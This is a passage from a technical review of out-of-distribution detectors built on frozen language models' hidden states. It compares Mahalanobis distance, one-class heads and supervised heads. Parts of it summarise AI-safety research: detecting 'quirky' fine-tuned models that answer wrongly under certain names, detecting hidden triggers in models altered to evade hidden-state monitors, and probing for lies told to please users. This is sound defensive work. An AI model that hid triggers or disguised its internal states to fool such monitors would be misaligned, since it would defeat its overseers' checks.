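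The noise also acts like shrinkage, because it adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance of the familiar texts in every direction. Barkley and colleagues set $\sigma$ to about 0.1 for every test. They chose this value by how well ReSCOPED separated images of house numbers from images of celebrity faces, so the choice depended on OOD images but not on OOD text. A broad range of noise levels worked nearly as well.

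The network has about 8 million parameters, and training takes two minutes on one GPU. Training runs for 150,000 steps of 256 examples each, which is about 2,560 passes through the 15,000 training requests of CLINC150. Scoring a 2,560-dimensional vector from Qwen3-4B adds about 5.4 milliseconds on an NVIDIA 4090. The Mahalanobis detector isn't much smaller, since a covariance matrix for vectors of that size has 6.6 million entries. But it needs no training run, and scoring takes little more than one matrix multiplication.

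Barkley and colleagues also scored a request after each token, using the mean of the hidden states up to that point. The early scores were unstable because each mean covered only a few tokens.

### Does the choice of detector matter less in larger models?

Both detectors used the same vectors, the mean over tokens of a frozen model's hidden states. With CLINC150, the OOD texts were its unsupported requests. With the film-review sentences of SST, they came from other text collections. These are the AUROCs:

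| Frozen model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

ReSCOPED was ahead in only one of the eight comparisons, by 0.024 with BERT on CLINC150. On SST, it was behind by 0.163 with BERT and by 0.175 with the smallest Qwen3 model.

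Barkley and colleagues argue that the choice of detector matters less as models grow, because better hidden states let both methods tell ID from OOD text. The Qwen3-4B results fit this. For text, however, the trend appears only on SST, across three sizes of one model family. On CLINC150, the two detectors were within 0.006 of each other at every Qwen3 size. The gap on SST closed almost entirely because ReSCOPED improved. Mahalanobis distance's performance hardly changed with model size, and its best result on SST came from BERT, the smallest and oldest model in the comparison.

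The evidence from images is broader, covering 51 of the study's 59 combinations of model and task. In a difficult test with 200 classes of ImageNet photographs as the reference set, the average gap between the detectors was 0.093 with the small version of the DINOv3 image model (Mahalanobis distance ahead), 0.037 with the medium one (ReSCOPED ahead) and 0.005 with the large one. Both detectors averaged about 0.88 with the large version, so the gap didn't close just because both had reached the maximum.

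Even if the trend holds for text, ReSCOPED and Mahalanobis distance could agree and both still miss unfamiliar text. Both reached only about 0.90 on CLINC150 with Qwen3-4B. Barkley and colleagues say that large frozen models rival or outperform fine-tuned ones. This holds for the fine-tuned BERT models in their comparison (at best 0.821 on CLINC150), but not for Podolskiy and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa. A service with a large frozen model has little reason to choose ReSCOPED over Mahalanobis distance, but another detector might do better than both.

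### Familiar input and abnormal behaviour

One-class detectors can also be used in AI safety to check whether a model is behaving normally. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag outputs that a model has produced by an unusual internal process, even if the input looks ordinary. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compared many detectors on this task, including several that use only trusted examples.

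Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were fine-tuned on questions about arithmetic, city populations, sentiment and other subjects. Each prompt contained a name. The training answer was correct if the name came from an "Alice-like" group, and followed a faulty rule of thumb if it came from a "Bob-like" group. The detectors were fitted to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested on hard questions with new names from both groups. A detector succeeded if it gave higher scores to the Bob-like prompts than to the Alice-like ones.

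This differs from OOD detection because every test prompt is unfamiliar, with a harder question and a new name. A good detector of unfamiliar input could give all of them high scores and still have an AUROC of 0.5, since only the Bob-like prompts count as abnormal. An earlier version of the test had just one name in each group, so a detector could do well by recognising "Alice". With Mistral, adding names lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance or left it unchanged on every task except modular addition.

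Several detectors used something other than raw hidden states. A sparse autoencoder turns a hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The simplest score based on these features counted the active ones that had never been active in the trusted examples. Another detector first passed the hidden states through a normalizing flow. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama, averaged separately over the arithmetic tasks, the other tasks and all ten.

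| Input and score | Five arithmetic tasks | Five other tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.489 | 0.741 |
| Hidden states, local outlier factor | 0.967 | 0.556 | 0.762 |
| Sparse features, Mahalanobis without correlations | 0.997 | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| Sparse features, number never active before | 0.997 | 0.477 | 0.737 |
| Flow output, Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.480 | 0.737 |
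| Flow, density | 0.659 | 0.503 | 0.581 |

Every detector except the flow's density was nearly perfect on arithmetic and close to chance on the other five tasks. The local outlier factor has the best overall average only because of those five tasks, where no detector was of much use. On three of them, there was little abnormal behaviour to detect because Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. But it had learned to do so for population and sentiment, and most detectors failed on those as well.

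The flow's density is weak evidence of how well a flow could work as a one-class head, because Johnston and colleagues trained the flow on the base model's hidden states, before any quirky fine-tuning, and not on the trusted examples. The density therefore measures how unusual a hidden state is for the base model. The Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output does use the trusted examples, and it did about as well as the distance on the raw hidden states.

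Mistral gave better results, with an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.846 for the local outlier factor. The best detector, which measured how changes inside the model would affect a small classifier's predictions, reached 0.852. AUROC again depended on the task, averaging 0.909 across all detectors for population but 0.488 for sentiment. No detector worked well on every task with both models.

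Different detectors also tended to do well on the same tasks and layers. Across these, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance on hidden states correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of the count of new sparse features. The correlation was only 0.60 with a detector based on how much each attention head affects the answer. That detector may pick up something different, but simply combining it with hidden states didn't improve the average.

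The successful cases all had a large separation between the two kinds of prompt. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the two group means by the total variance of the hidden states. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The earlier idealised example with 4,096 dimensions fits this pattern. A shift of 5 gives a ratio of 0.006 and a Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.58, while a shift of 30 gives a ratio of about 0.21 and near-perfect detection.

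Adding unlabelled data helped more than switching to a different one-class detector. When Johnston and colleagues let a detector use the unlabelled test prompts as well as the trusted ones, the best average rose from 0.762 to 0.791 with Llama and from 0.852 to 0.936 with Mistral. Their method gives extra weight to the direction in which the test prompts vary much more than the trusted ones do. This partly solves the Mahalanobis distance's problem with small shifts. A bank could do something similar with a month of unlabelled requests if enough of them were unfamiliar.

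An attacker can also evade a detector that uses hidden states by crafting inputs whose hidden states look normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore compare losses instead. They make many small changes to the model's weights and check whether its loss on the new input rises and falls together with its loss on trusted examples. On language models with hidden triggers, this method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98, even when the models had been altered to disguise the triggers in their hidden states.

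### Counting which features follow one another

Shaheen and Mendelson apply sparse autoencoders to ordinary OOD detection and track how the active features change from layer to layer. They use Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and existing autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer. For each text and layer, they average the features over tokens, remove those common in all kinds of text and keep the ten strongest.

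The detector then counts how often feature $i$ at one layer occurs together with feature $j$ at the next layer in familiar text. With $C(i,j)$ as this count, $N(i)$ as the total of the counts for feature $i$, $D$ as the number of features and $\alpha$ as a small constant, the estimated transition probability is

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{C(i,j) + \alpha}{N(i) + \alpha D}.$$

The OOD score is the average of $-\log p(j \mid i)$ over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers. Suppose 1,000 of the bank's requests activate a feature for payments, and 900 of these also activate a feature for bank accounts at the next layer. Each request has ten active features at that layer, so $N(i)$ is 10,000. With $\alpha = 1$ and 16,384 features, this transition adds 3.4 to the sum, while one that never occurs in the reference set adds 10.2.

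The constant $\alpha$ keeps the score finite when a text contains a transition that is absent from the reference set. Most possible transitions are absent from a reference set of realistic size.

Shaheen and Mendelson compared this score with the likelihood ratio of Zhang and colleagues, which requires a fine-tuned copy of the model. The table gives AUROCs, with the four AG News splits averaged.

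| Reference set and OOD data | Transitions, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, SST-2 | 0.978 | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 20 Newsgroups, IMDB | 0.917 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| AG News, other topics | 0.920 | 0.853 | 0.765 | 0.753 |
| ROSTD | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| SNIPS | 0.970 | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| CLINC150 | 0.739 | 0.836 | 0.866 | 0.849 |

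The transition score was clearly better only on AG News. The comparison leaves out Mahalanobis distance, the more obvious alternative for a service operator who wants to keep the model frozen. Results from other studies suggest it would be hard to beat. Mahalanobis distance was almost perfect on frozen LLaMA models with 20 Newsgroups as the reference set, and on CLINC150 it did better on Qwen3-0.6B than the transition score did on a Gemma model about 15 times as large. These results come from different models, so a direct test is still needed.

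Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the weak result on CLINC150 to features that are too coarse. Many of the dataset's narrow intents activate the same features, so a request outside all of them can still produce familiar transitions. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the larger model's better result. However, coarse features alone don't explain why the larger model did worse than the smaller one on AG News, ROSTD and SNIPS.

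The study also tested whether a trained network would improve on counting. On AG News, counts had an average AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.910 for a recurrent network that learned to predict the next layer's features and 0.912 for a sequence-learning model called hierarchical temporal memory. Most of the useful information was apparently in pairs of neighbouring layers, where counting is enough. In a simpler version of the score, transitions across one layer did better than the features of single layers (0.916 against 0.845), and transitions across two layers added nothing (0.913).

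Shaheen and Mendelson also tested hierarchical temporal memory without the autoencoder. They kept the 32 strongest coordinates of each raw hidden state and recorded only which ones they were, not their values. The AUROC was 0.753. This shows that raw coordinates make poor on/off features, but it isn't evidence against a Mahalanobis distance, which uses the value of every coordinate.

Sparse features have the practical advantage that a person can inspect them. With business news as the reference set, the detector accepted a technology article about a computer maker's quarterly loss. The transitions that contributed most involved features for acquisitions and financial results, so the article was close to business news. A Mahalanobis distance gives only a number, so a bank using it would have a harder time finding out why its assistant had rejected a customer.

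### Learning what safe prompts look like

*Trust The Typical* provides only indirect evidence for one-class heads on hidden states, though it seems at first to be the strongest case for them. Its detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags those that differ from them. T3 uses vectors from three separate sentence-embedding models, not from the hidden states of the model it protects. It also targets harmful content, which may or may not be unfamiliar.

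T3 doesn't fit its one-class head to the embeddings directly. It first computes four numbers from each embedding model, using balls that reach from a text to its $k$-th nearest neighbour:

- Precision is 1 if the new prompt lies inside the ball around at least one safe reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.
- Density measures how many of these balls contain the new prompt.
- Recall uses a ball around the new prompt that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other test prompts. It is the share of reference prompts inside that ball.
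- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains any reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

This gives 12 numbers per prompt, and T3 fits a one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture to them. With the SVM, the AUROC was 0.994 on OffensEval's offensive messages, compared with 0.803 for nearest neighbours and 0.726 for Mahalanobis distance on one model's embeddings. On AdvBench's harmful requests, the SVM reached 0.958, while both distances did worse than chance (0.425 and 0.272).

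But recall and coverage depend on the other test prompts. In a benchmark, hundreds of toxic messages from one source can lie close together, so the ball around each is small and contains no safe prompts. If one of those messages arrived among ordinary requests, its nearest test neighbours would probably be farther away, and the larger ball could well contain safe prompts, which could change the message's score. Unlike a simple distance that scores one prompt at a time, T3 therefore uses unlabelled test data, as did the more successful detectors of quirky behaviour.

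In an ablation without recall and coverage, T3 wrongly flagged between 21% and 35% of safe prompts in four tests when set to catch 95% of the harmful ones. With all four measures, it flagged at most 1.6%. The version without recall and coverage still had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97, so T3 may have some advantage over a plain distance even on single prompts. That advantage would be easier to judge if the distances had also used all three embedding models.

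The results for simple distances also vary too much within the paper to serve as a firm baseline. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944 in an illustration with 10,000 safe prompts from a single dataset and 2,000 toxic ones. In the main toxicity tests, where the safe prompts came from several datasets, its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.73. The single Gaussian used by Mahalanobis distance may describe one source of prompts much better than a mixture. If so, a more flexible head would have an advantage in a general chat assistant, but little in one that handles only bank transfers.

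T3 fails when safe and harmful texts are alike. On pairs of preferred and rejected chatbot replies, which often differed only slightly in wording, neither T3 nor any other method compared did better than chance. When the reference set was mathematics and the OOD texts were about philosophy, literature or cooking, nearly every method was close to perfect. That test is much more like a bank's problem with museum questions than toxicity detection is. A one-class head has almost no room to improve on a distance there.

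## Does a head trained on examples of unfamiliar text do better, and on which inputs?

A supervised head, unlike a one-class head, also trains on examples of unfamiliar text, so it can learn to use a small difference that a distance score would miss. It can be far more accurate than a distance score when new unfamiliar text resembles the unfamiliar examples it trained on. On other kinds of unfamiliar text, it can do worse than a distance score, and sometimes worse than chance.

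The most direct evidence comes from SCOPE (Li et al., June 2026), a system for rejecting requests an assistant isn't meant to handle.

### Two linear heads

SCOPE has two heads. Both read the last token's hidden state $z$ at a single layer of a frozen model. The logistic head computes

$$s(z) = \sigma(w^\top z + b), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that familiar texts score close to 0 and OOD texts close to 1. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the head has 4,097 parameters.

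The mean-difference head is simpler. It takes the mean vector of each class and measures how far a new text lies along the line from one to the other:

$$s(z) = \frac{(\mu_{\text{OOD}}-\mu_{\text{ID}})^\top (z-\mu_{\text{ID}})}{\|\mu_{\text{OOD}}-\mu_{\text{ID}}\|}$$

The idealised service with 4,096 dimensions learned its direction this way. The method worked well there because the hidden states had the same spread in every direction. Real hidden states don't, and the two-dimensional bank example shows how uneven spread hurts the mean-difference head. Suppose unsupported requests centre on (1, 2) and vary as much as transfers do, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. The large variation in the first coordinate adds noise to the head's score, and its AUROC is only 0.80.

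The best linear head divides each coordinate's difference by its variance, which gives weights of 1/16 and 2/0.25 = 8. It nearly ignores the first coordinate and reaches 0.998. Logistic regression can learn such weights from examples without inverting a covariance matrix.

### Data splits and the layer search

Li and colleagues use 70% of the familiar texts to train the head, 10% to set its threshold and 20% for the final test. They use 70% of the OOD examples for training and 30% for choosing a layer. They train a head at every layer, keep the one with the highest AUROC on this 30%, and only then score the final OOD texts.

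The search calculates AUROC using the same familiar texts that the head was trained on, so the estimate is too high and may lead to a poor choice of layer. The final test isn't affected, because it uses separate texts.

Li and colleagues ran the system on seven frozen models: LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Falcon-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters). Within the Qwen2.5 family, detection generally improved with model size, and the chosen layer stayed at a similar relative depth.

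### A threshold with a bound on false rejections

SCOPE sets its threshold by conformal calibration, which uses only familiar text. Suppose the bank scores 100 transfer requests that the head hasn't trained on and takes the 95th-lowest score as its threshold. If the next transfer request comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top six places, so the chance of a false rejection is 6/101, or 5.9%.

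The general bound for $M$ calibration texts and a target rate of $\varepsilon$ is

$$P(\text{false rejection}) \le \varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}.$$

With a target of 5%, the bound is 6.0% for 100 requests and 5.1% for 1,000.

This bound holds on average over the calibration sets the bank might have drawn. With 100 calibration requests, the true rejection rate for familiar text at a particular threshold has a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, on CLINC150 banking requests, the head rejected 8.6% of familiar texts when the target was 5%. The bound also fails if customers start to write differently from those in the calibration set.

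Calibration doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any OOD text. It works equally well with a Mahalanobis distance, so it is a reason to set thresholds carefully but not to train a head.

SCOPE adds a sequential test for whether the head rejects more of a stream of requests than the bound allows. With its default settings and a bound of 6%, each rejection multiplies an evidence score by 5 and each acceptance multiplies it by 0.74. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches 100, and a stream of familiar text has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering one. But the score tends to grow only if the head rejects more than about 15% of the stream, so a bank where 1 request in 100 is unfamiliar would probably never get an alarm.

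### A large advantage on LLaMA2-7B

Li and colleagues first compared their heads with standard detectors on LLaMA2-7B. The heads used the selected layer, while the Mahalanobis distance used the last one. These are the AUROCs:

| Reference set | Mahalanobis | Mean-difference head | Logistic head |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.986 |
| CLINC150, banking | 0.799 | 0.804 | 0.9999 |
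| CLINC150, travel | 0.861 | 0.809 | 1.000 |
| Banking77 | 0.671 | 0.700 | 0.958 |

On the first two reference sets, the distance already works so well that a trained head can barely improve on it. On requests, the logistic head does far better than the distance. The mean-difference head was also trained on OOD examples but does about as poorly as the distance, so labels aren't enough if the head can't weight the directions properly.

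The size of the lead is less certain because the baselines may be too weak. Mahalanobis distance does worse here than in the 2023 LLaMA experiments, where a frozen 7B model reached about 0.90 on both banking and travel requests, even though Liu and colleagues had split each domain by intent. Cosine distance fell further, from 0.891 to 0.534 on banking. Li and colleagues' own results also suggest that the Mahalanobis baseline is poor, since the model's confidence in its next token did better on both CLINC150 tests (0.890 and 0.912). Cosine distance and the energy score have identical AUROC and FPR95 results on Banking77, to four decimal places, so at least one of them may contain a copying error.

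Li and colleagues don't list the OOD data for these five tests, so it's unclear how closely the training examples matched the test examples. A close match would explain the near-perfect scores on requests.

### When every detector reads the same layer

Unlike the first comparison, the second has all detectors read the same layer, the one selected for the head. Conformal calibration sets every threshold with a 5% target. Li and colleagues list the out-of-distribution (OOD) examples used to train each head.

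| Reference set | OOD examples for training | OOD test data | Logistic head: AUROC, share caught | Mahalanobis: AUROC, share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | RTE | WMT14 translation data | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% |
| 20 Newsgroups | TREC questions | MNLI | 0.75, 40% | 0.84, 0% |
| CLINC150, travel | CLINC150 near-domain split | CLINC150, banking | 0.98, 94% | 0.99, 92% |
| Banking77, 38 intents | Banking77, unsupported side | Banking77, other 39 intents | 0.45, 4% | 0.70, 18% |
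| Banking77, same 38 intents | 20 Newsgroups | 500 paraphrases | 0.60, 13% | 1.00, 100% |

With travel requests as the reference set, the distance does as well as the head when it is computed from a good layer. Some of the head's advantage in the first comparison may therefore have come from the choice of layer, though choosing the layer still required OOD examples.

With 20 Newsgroups, the distance ranked texts better, but only the head detected any OOD texts at its threshold. The head's AUROC varied more between random splits than the distance's did, with a standard deviation of 0.19 compared with 0.02. The direction the head learned from short questions evidently didn't transfer reliably to MNLI's sentence pairs.

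The Banking77 result is the hardest to understand. The logistic head had an AUROC of 0.958 in the first comparison and 0.45 in the second. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to the intents having similar meanings, but the first comparison used the same dataset.

The paper's appendix makes the contradiction worse. Banking77 has 77 intents, and the test treats 38 as familiar and the other 39 as unsupported, or OOD. If the training examples came from the unsupported intents, as the appendix states, they must have come from those same 39. The head would then have seen other requests of the kinds it was tested on and should have scored much closer to 0.958. The choice of model doesn't explain the drop, because a separate study of this split tested seven models, including LLaMA2-7B, and scores were low across them.

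The head in the second comparison may have been trained on different OOD data, such as the newsgroup posts listed for the paraphrase test. A head can learn to separate bank requests from newsgroup posts without learning to separate one bank request from another, and such a head would score near 0.5. The paper doesn't confirm this explanation. Until someone reruns the test, neither number is a firm estimate of how well a supervised head handles closely related intents.

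The head rejected only 13% of the paraphrased bank requests because it had learned to recognise newsgroup posts, not reworded requests. The Mahalanobis distance rejected all of them. For a bank that accepts valid requests however they are phrased, these rejections are errors. Because a language model wrote the paraphrases, the distance might also reject requests from customers who use AI to draft them.

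### Why a head can fail on a new kind of text

A linear head scores a text by its position along one direction, and training chooses the direction that separates the examples it was shown. In the idealised setting with equal spread in every direction, suppose a head has learned the direction of one shift perfectly. A new kind of text has a shift of length $r$ at an angle $\theta$ to the first. The head detects only the part of the new shift along its own direction:

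$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With a shift of length 5, the head's AUROC is 0.9998 when the two directions are the same and still 0.96 when they are 60 degrees apart. At a right angle it is 0.5. If $\cos\theta$ is −0.2, it drops to 0.24, because the new texts have moved slightly away from the OOD examples and the head scores them as more familiar than the familiar texts. The Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.58 at every angle.

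Directions learned for recognising false statements can differ greatly between datasets. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained heads to separate correct answers from hallucinated ones. The mean-difference directions for their three datasets were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.12. In a small pilot, a head reached an AUROC of 0.943 on prepared pairs of answers, but the mean-difference direction from those pairs scored only 0.477 on answers the model had generated itself.

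*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that heads trained on ordinary true and false statements transferred well between subjects such as logic and fiction. Their AUROCs were only about 0.55, close to chance, when a model lied to agree with a user or when the user had asked it to be dishonest. A head trained on the requested dishonesty scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, which means it usually ranked true and false ones in the wrong order. Yet a single linear head trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so a direction that works for many kinds can exist even when training on one kind doesn't find it.

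### Predicting whether a head will transfer

If heads fail because their directions differ, comparing the directions should predict the failure. Ordinary cosine similarity does this poorly because it counts every dimension equally, including those in which the texts hardly vary. Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this. Let $u$ be the weights of the existing head, $v$ those of a head trained on the new kind of text, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the new data with both classes included:

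$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v) = \frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}}$$

The formula gives the correlation between the two heads' linear scores on the new texts. It uses $\Sigma$, where the Mahalanobis distance uses $\Sigma^{-1}$, because the formula compares weights rather than texts.

Suppose the new data have two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5, and the heads have weights (1, 4) and (1, −4). The weights point in nearly opposite directions, with an ordinary cosine of −0.88, but their Mahalanobis cosine is (16 − 4)/(16 + 4) = 0.6. The heads give the second coordinate opposite signs, but the first coordinate varies so much more that they rank most texts similarly.

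Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (June 2026) tested the measure on three language models and 24 datasets in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. In every condition, a linear fit on this similarity explained at least 93% of the variation in the transferred head's AUROC. With ordinary cosine similarity, the figure fell as low as 6%. The heads detected truthfulness, gender and the labels of general language tasks. Nobody has repeated the test with heads that detect OOD input.

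The paper also derives why the relationship is almost straight. Let $s$ be the distance between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within a class. For Gaussian scores and equally large classes,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma(u,v) \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}.$$

The approximation holds when the best linear head separates the new classes almost perfectly. At $s = 1$ the AUROC is 0.76 and the similarity is 0.45, and at $s = 2$ they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as $s$ grows, so AUROC plotted against similarity is roughly a straight line. A similarity of zero predicts an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance, and a negative similarity predicts an AUROC below 0.5, which means the ranking is reversed.

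The relationship weakens if the comparison head is a mean-difference head (79% of the variation explained) or if one class is much larger than the other. Computing the similarity also requires labelled examples of the new kind of text to train $v$. A bank with those labels could measure its old head's AUROC directly or retrain the head, so the similarity is more useful for explaining a failure than for warning of one.

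### Training on a wide range of OOD text

If training on all kinds of false statement produces a more general head, a broad collection of OOD text might do the same for unfamiliar input. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with AP-OOD, a head that reads all of a text's token vectors. It learns $M$ directions $w_j$. For each direction it takes a weighted mean of the tokens, $\bar z_j$, which favours the tokens farthest along $w_j$. A vector $\mu_j$ summarises the reference set's tokens in the same way, and the distance is

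$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(w_j^\top \bar z_j - w_j^\top \mu_j\right)^2.$$

With equal token weights and as many directions as dimensions, this formula can reproduce the Mahalanobis distance. When OOD examples are available, training uses $e^{-d^2}$ as the probability that a text is familiar. This probability is 1 at a distance of zero and about 0.05 at $d^2 = 3$, so training decreases the distances of familiar texts and increases those of the OOD examples. A deviation either way along a learned direction counts as unusual because the differences are squared. A logistic head would classify texts as familiar if they deviated in the opposite direction from the OOD examples.

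Hofmann and colleagues used PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC news, and kept it frozen. They trained the head on 100,000 familiar articles and up to 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages. The test texts came from other news publishers, Reddit and casual dialogues. Training on more web pages raised the AUROC.

But AP-OOD already averaged 0.989 without any OOD examples, compared with 0.884 for Mahalanobis distance on averaged tokens. Most of the improvement over the distance in this test therefore came from how the head combines tokens, not from supervision. Most other comparisons with simple distances have given weaker results for one-class heads. AP-OOD's advantage was much smaller on a translation task, at 0.748 against 0.710.

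A head trained on broad OOD data still depends on the examples chosen. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the choice of OOD texts shapes the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text, which may then be wrong for the inputs a service receives. For example, training a bank's detection head on web pages may teach it to reject questions about museums without teaching it anything about mortgages.

### Can a detector learn to recognise anything unfamiliar?

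Training a detector without OOD examples is not guaranteed to avoid the problem. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that, in general, no method can guarantee recognising every kind of unfamiliar text without such examples, even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

The bank's reference set of 1,000 transfer requests leaves gaps between their vectors. If unfamiliar text can lie arbitrarily close to familiar text, you can't tell from the 1,000 requests whether the gaps contain more transfer requests or something else. Collecting more requests shrinks the gaps but never closes them.

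Detection becomes learnable under further assumptions, such as a minimum distance $\tau$ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The detector can then accept everything within $\tau$ of a reference text and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false rejections become rarer as the reference set grows. This rule is a nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$, without rescaling the vectors. Another sufficient assumption is that the two groups don't overlap and the probability density of either group changes smoothly. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known maximum size, the number of reference texts needed for a given accuracy can be fixed in advance.

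These are possibility results, and a service can't easily use them. It doesn't know $\tau$, and if familiar texts vary in many directions, covering their region with small balls could take an enormous number of them. A minimum distance is plausible for medical questions but much less so for near-OOD requests. "What is in my account?" may well be closer to some transfer request than two ordinary transfer requests are to each other. Labelled OOD examples help locate the boundary for near-OOD requests, but only around the kinds of request they cover.

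### What unlabelled requests can add

The requests a service receives are a natural source of relevant OOD text, although nobody has labelled them. Unlabelled data already helped with the detection of quirky model behaviour. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, study the idea for images with a method called SAL. It assumes that a share $\pi$ of the incoming data is OOD:

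$$P_{\text{incoming}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{ID}} + \pi\,P_{\text{OOD}}$$

SAL trains a classifier on labelled familiar images. For each incoming image, it computes the gradient, which describes how the classifier's weights should change to fit that image better. It subtracts the average gradient of the familiar images and finds the direction in which the remaining gradients are largest. SAL treats images whose gradients lie far along this direction as candidate outliers and trains a detector to separate them from the familiar images.

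With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and 10% of the incoming images OOD, SAL wrongly accepted 1.9% of OOD images on average, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. The best method that didn't use incoming data accepted 42.8%. However, the final OOD images came from the same dataset as those mixed into the incoming data. The result therefore shows how well a detector can learn to reject the kinds of OOD input in its unlabelled data, but it is little evidence about new kinds that appear later. Du and colleagues also trained the image network itself, so SAL isn't a head on a frozen model.

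The candidates are never all correct. In one CIFAR-100 test, the filter wrongly selected 3.7% of the familiar images and missed 30% of the unfamiliar ones. At those rates, 1,000 requests, including 100 unfamiliar ones, would yield about 70 correct candidates and 33 wrong ones. If only 10 of the requests were unfamiliar, about 7 candidates would be correct and 37 wrong. A bank whose customers rarely ask about anything but banking would do better to have a person check the candidates before training on them.

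### How large should the head be?

A larger head can learn a more complicated boundary, but Lee and colleagues found no benefit from one when detecting hallucinations. These are their average AUROCs over three models and three datasets:

| Head | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 |
| Linear discriminant with a shrunken covariance matrix | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |

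A neural network with 256 hidden units scored within 0.002 of the logistic head in every test, and none of twelve more elaborate designs beat the logistic head. The large difference between the first two rows comes from accounting for the covariance, as in the two-dimensional example.

Lee and colleagues also removed the mean-difference direction from the hidden states, and detection fell to chance. They take this as evidence that the signal is mainly a shift along that direction. This evidence is weak, because removing the direction makes the two class means identical, which leaves a linear head almost nothing to use even if the signal was spread across many dimensions.

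The strength of the penalty mattered more than the size of the head. On chat versions of the models, a stronger penalty raised the logistic head's AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957. Compressing the hidden states to three dimensions chosen using the labels worked better than the logistic head on the full vector with 200 labelled examples or fewer, but worse with 500 or more.

These findings may not fully apply to unfamiliar input. Lee and colleagues compared two well-defined classes, but OOD text can lie on several sides of the familiar texts, and a single linear boundary can separate it on only one side. Hofmann and colleagues found that more directions helped. Their largest AP-OOD head had 16 times as many parameters as the Mahalanobis distance and reached an average AUROC of 0.994 on the summarisation task. They trained that head without OOD examples, so the best size for a supervised OOD head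 is still unknown. A penalised logistic head is a sensible first choice for a service with a few hundred labels.

### Updating a head after deployment

A small head is easy to retrain. Lee and colleagues took about 30 seconds to train and score logistic heads at every layer with 5,000 examples. When new kinds of unfamiliar request appear, the bank can label some, add them to the head's training data and retrain it. The bank must then recalibrate the threshold on familiar requests that weren't used to train the new head, because the old bound applied to the old head's scores.

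Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, go further and let unfamiliar inputs trigger the updates. They fine-tuned all 137 million parameters of GPT-2 to separate safe prompts from harmful ones, using training data that also included 17,176 OOD examples. A Mahalanobis distance on the model's second-to-last layer flags prompts unlike the ordinary ones, and each flagged prompt leads to a small update of matrices added to the model. The distance caught 95.5% of the OOD prompts in their test, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were OOD.

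In a simulation with ten new kinds of harmful prompt, the system needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate for each kind. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at about 0.85 on familiar prompts. Updating all the weights instead lowered that score to 0.80.

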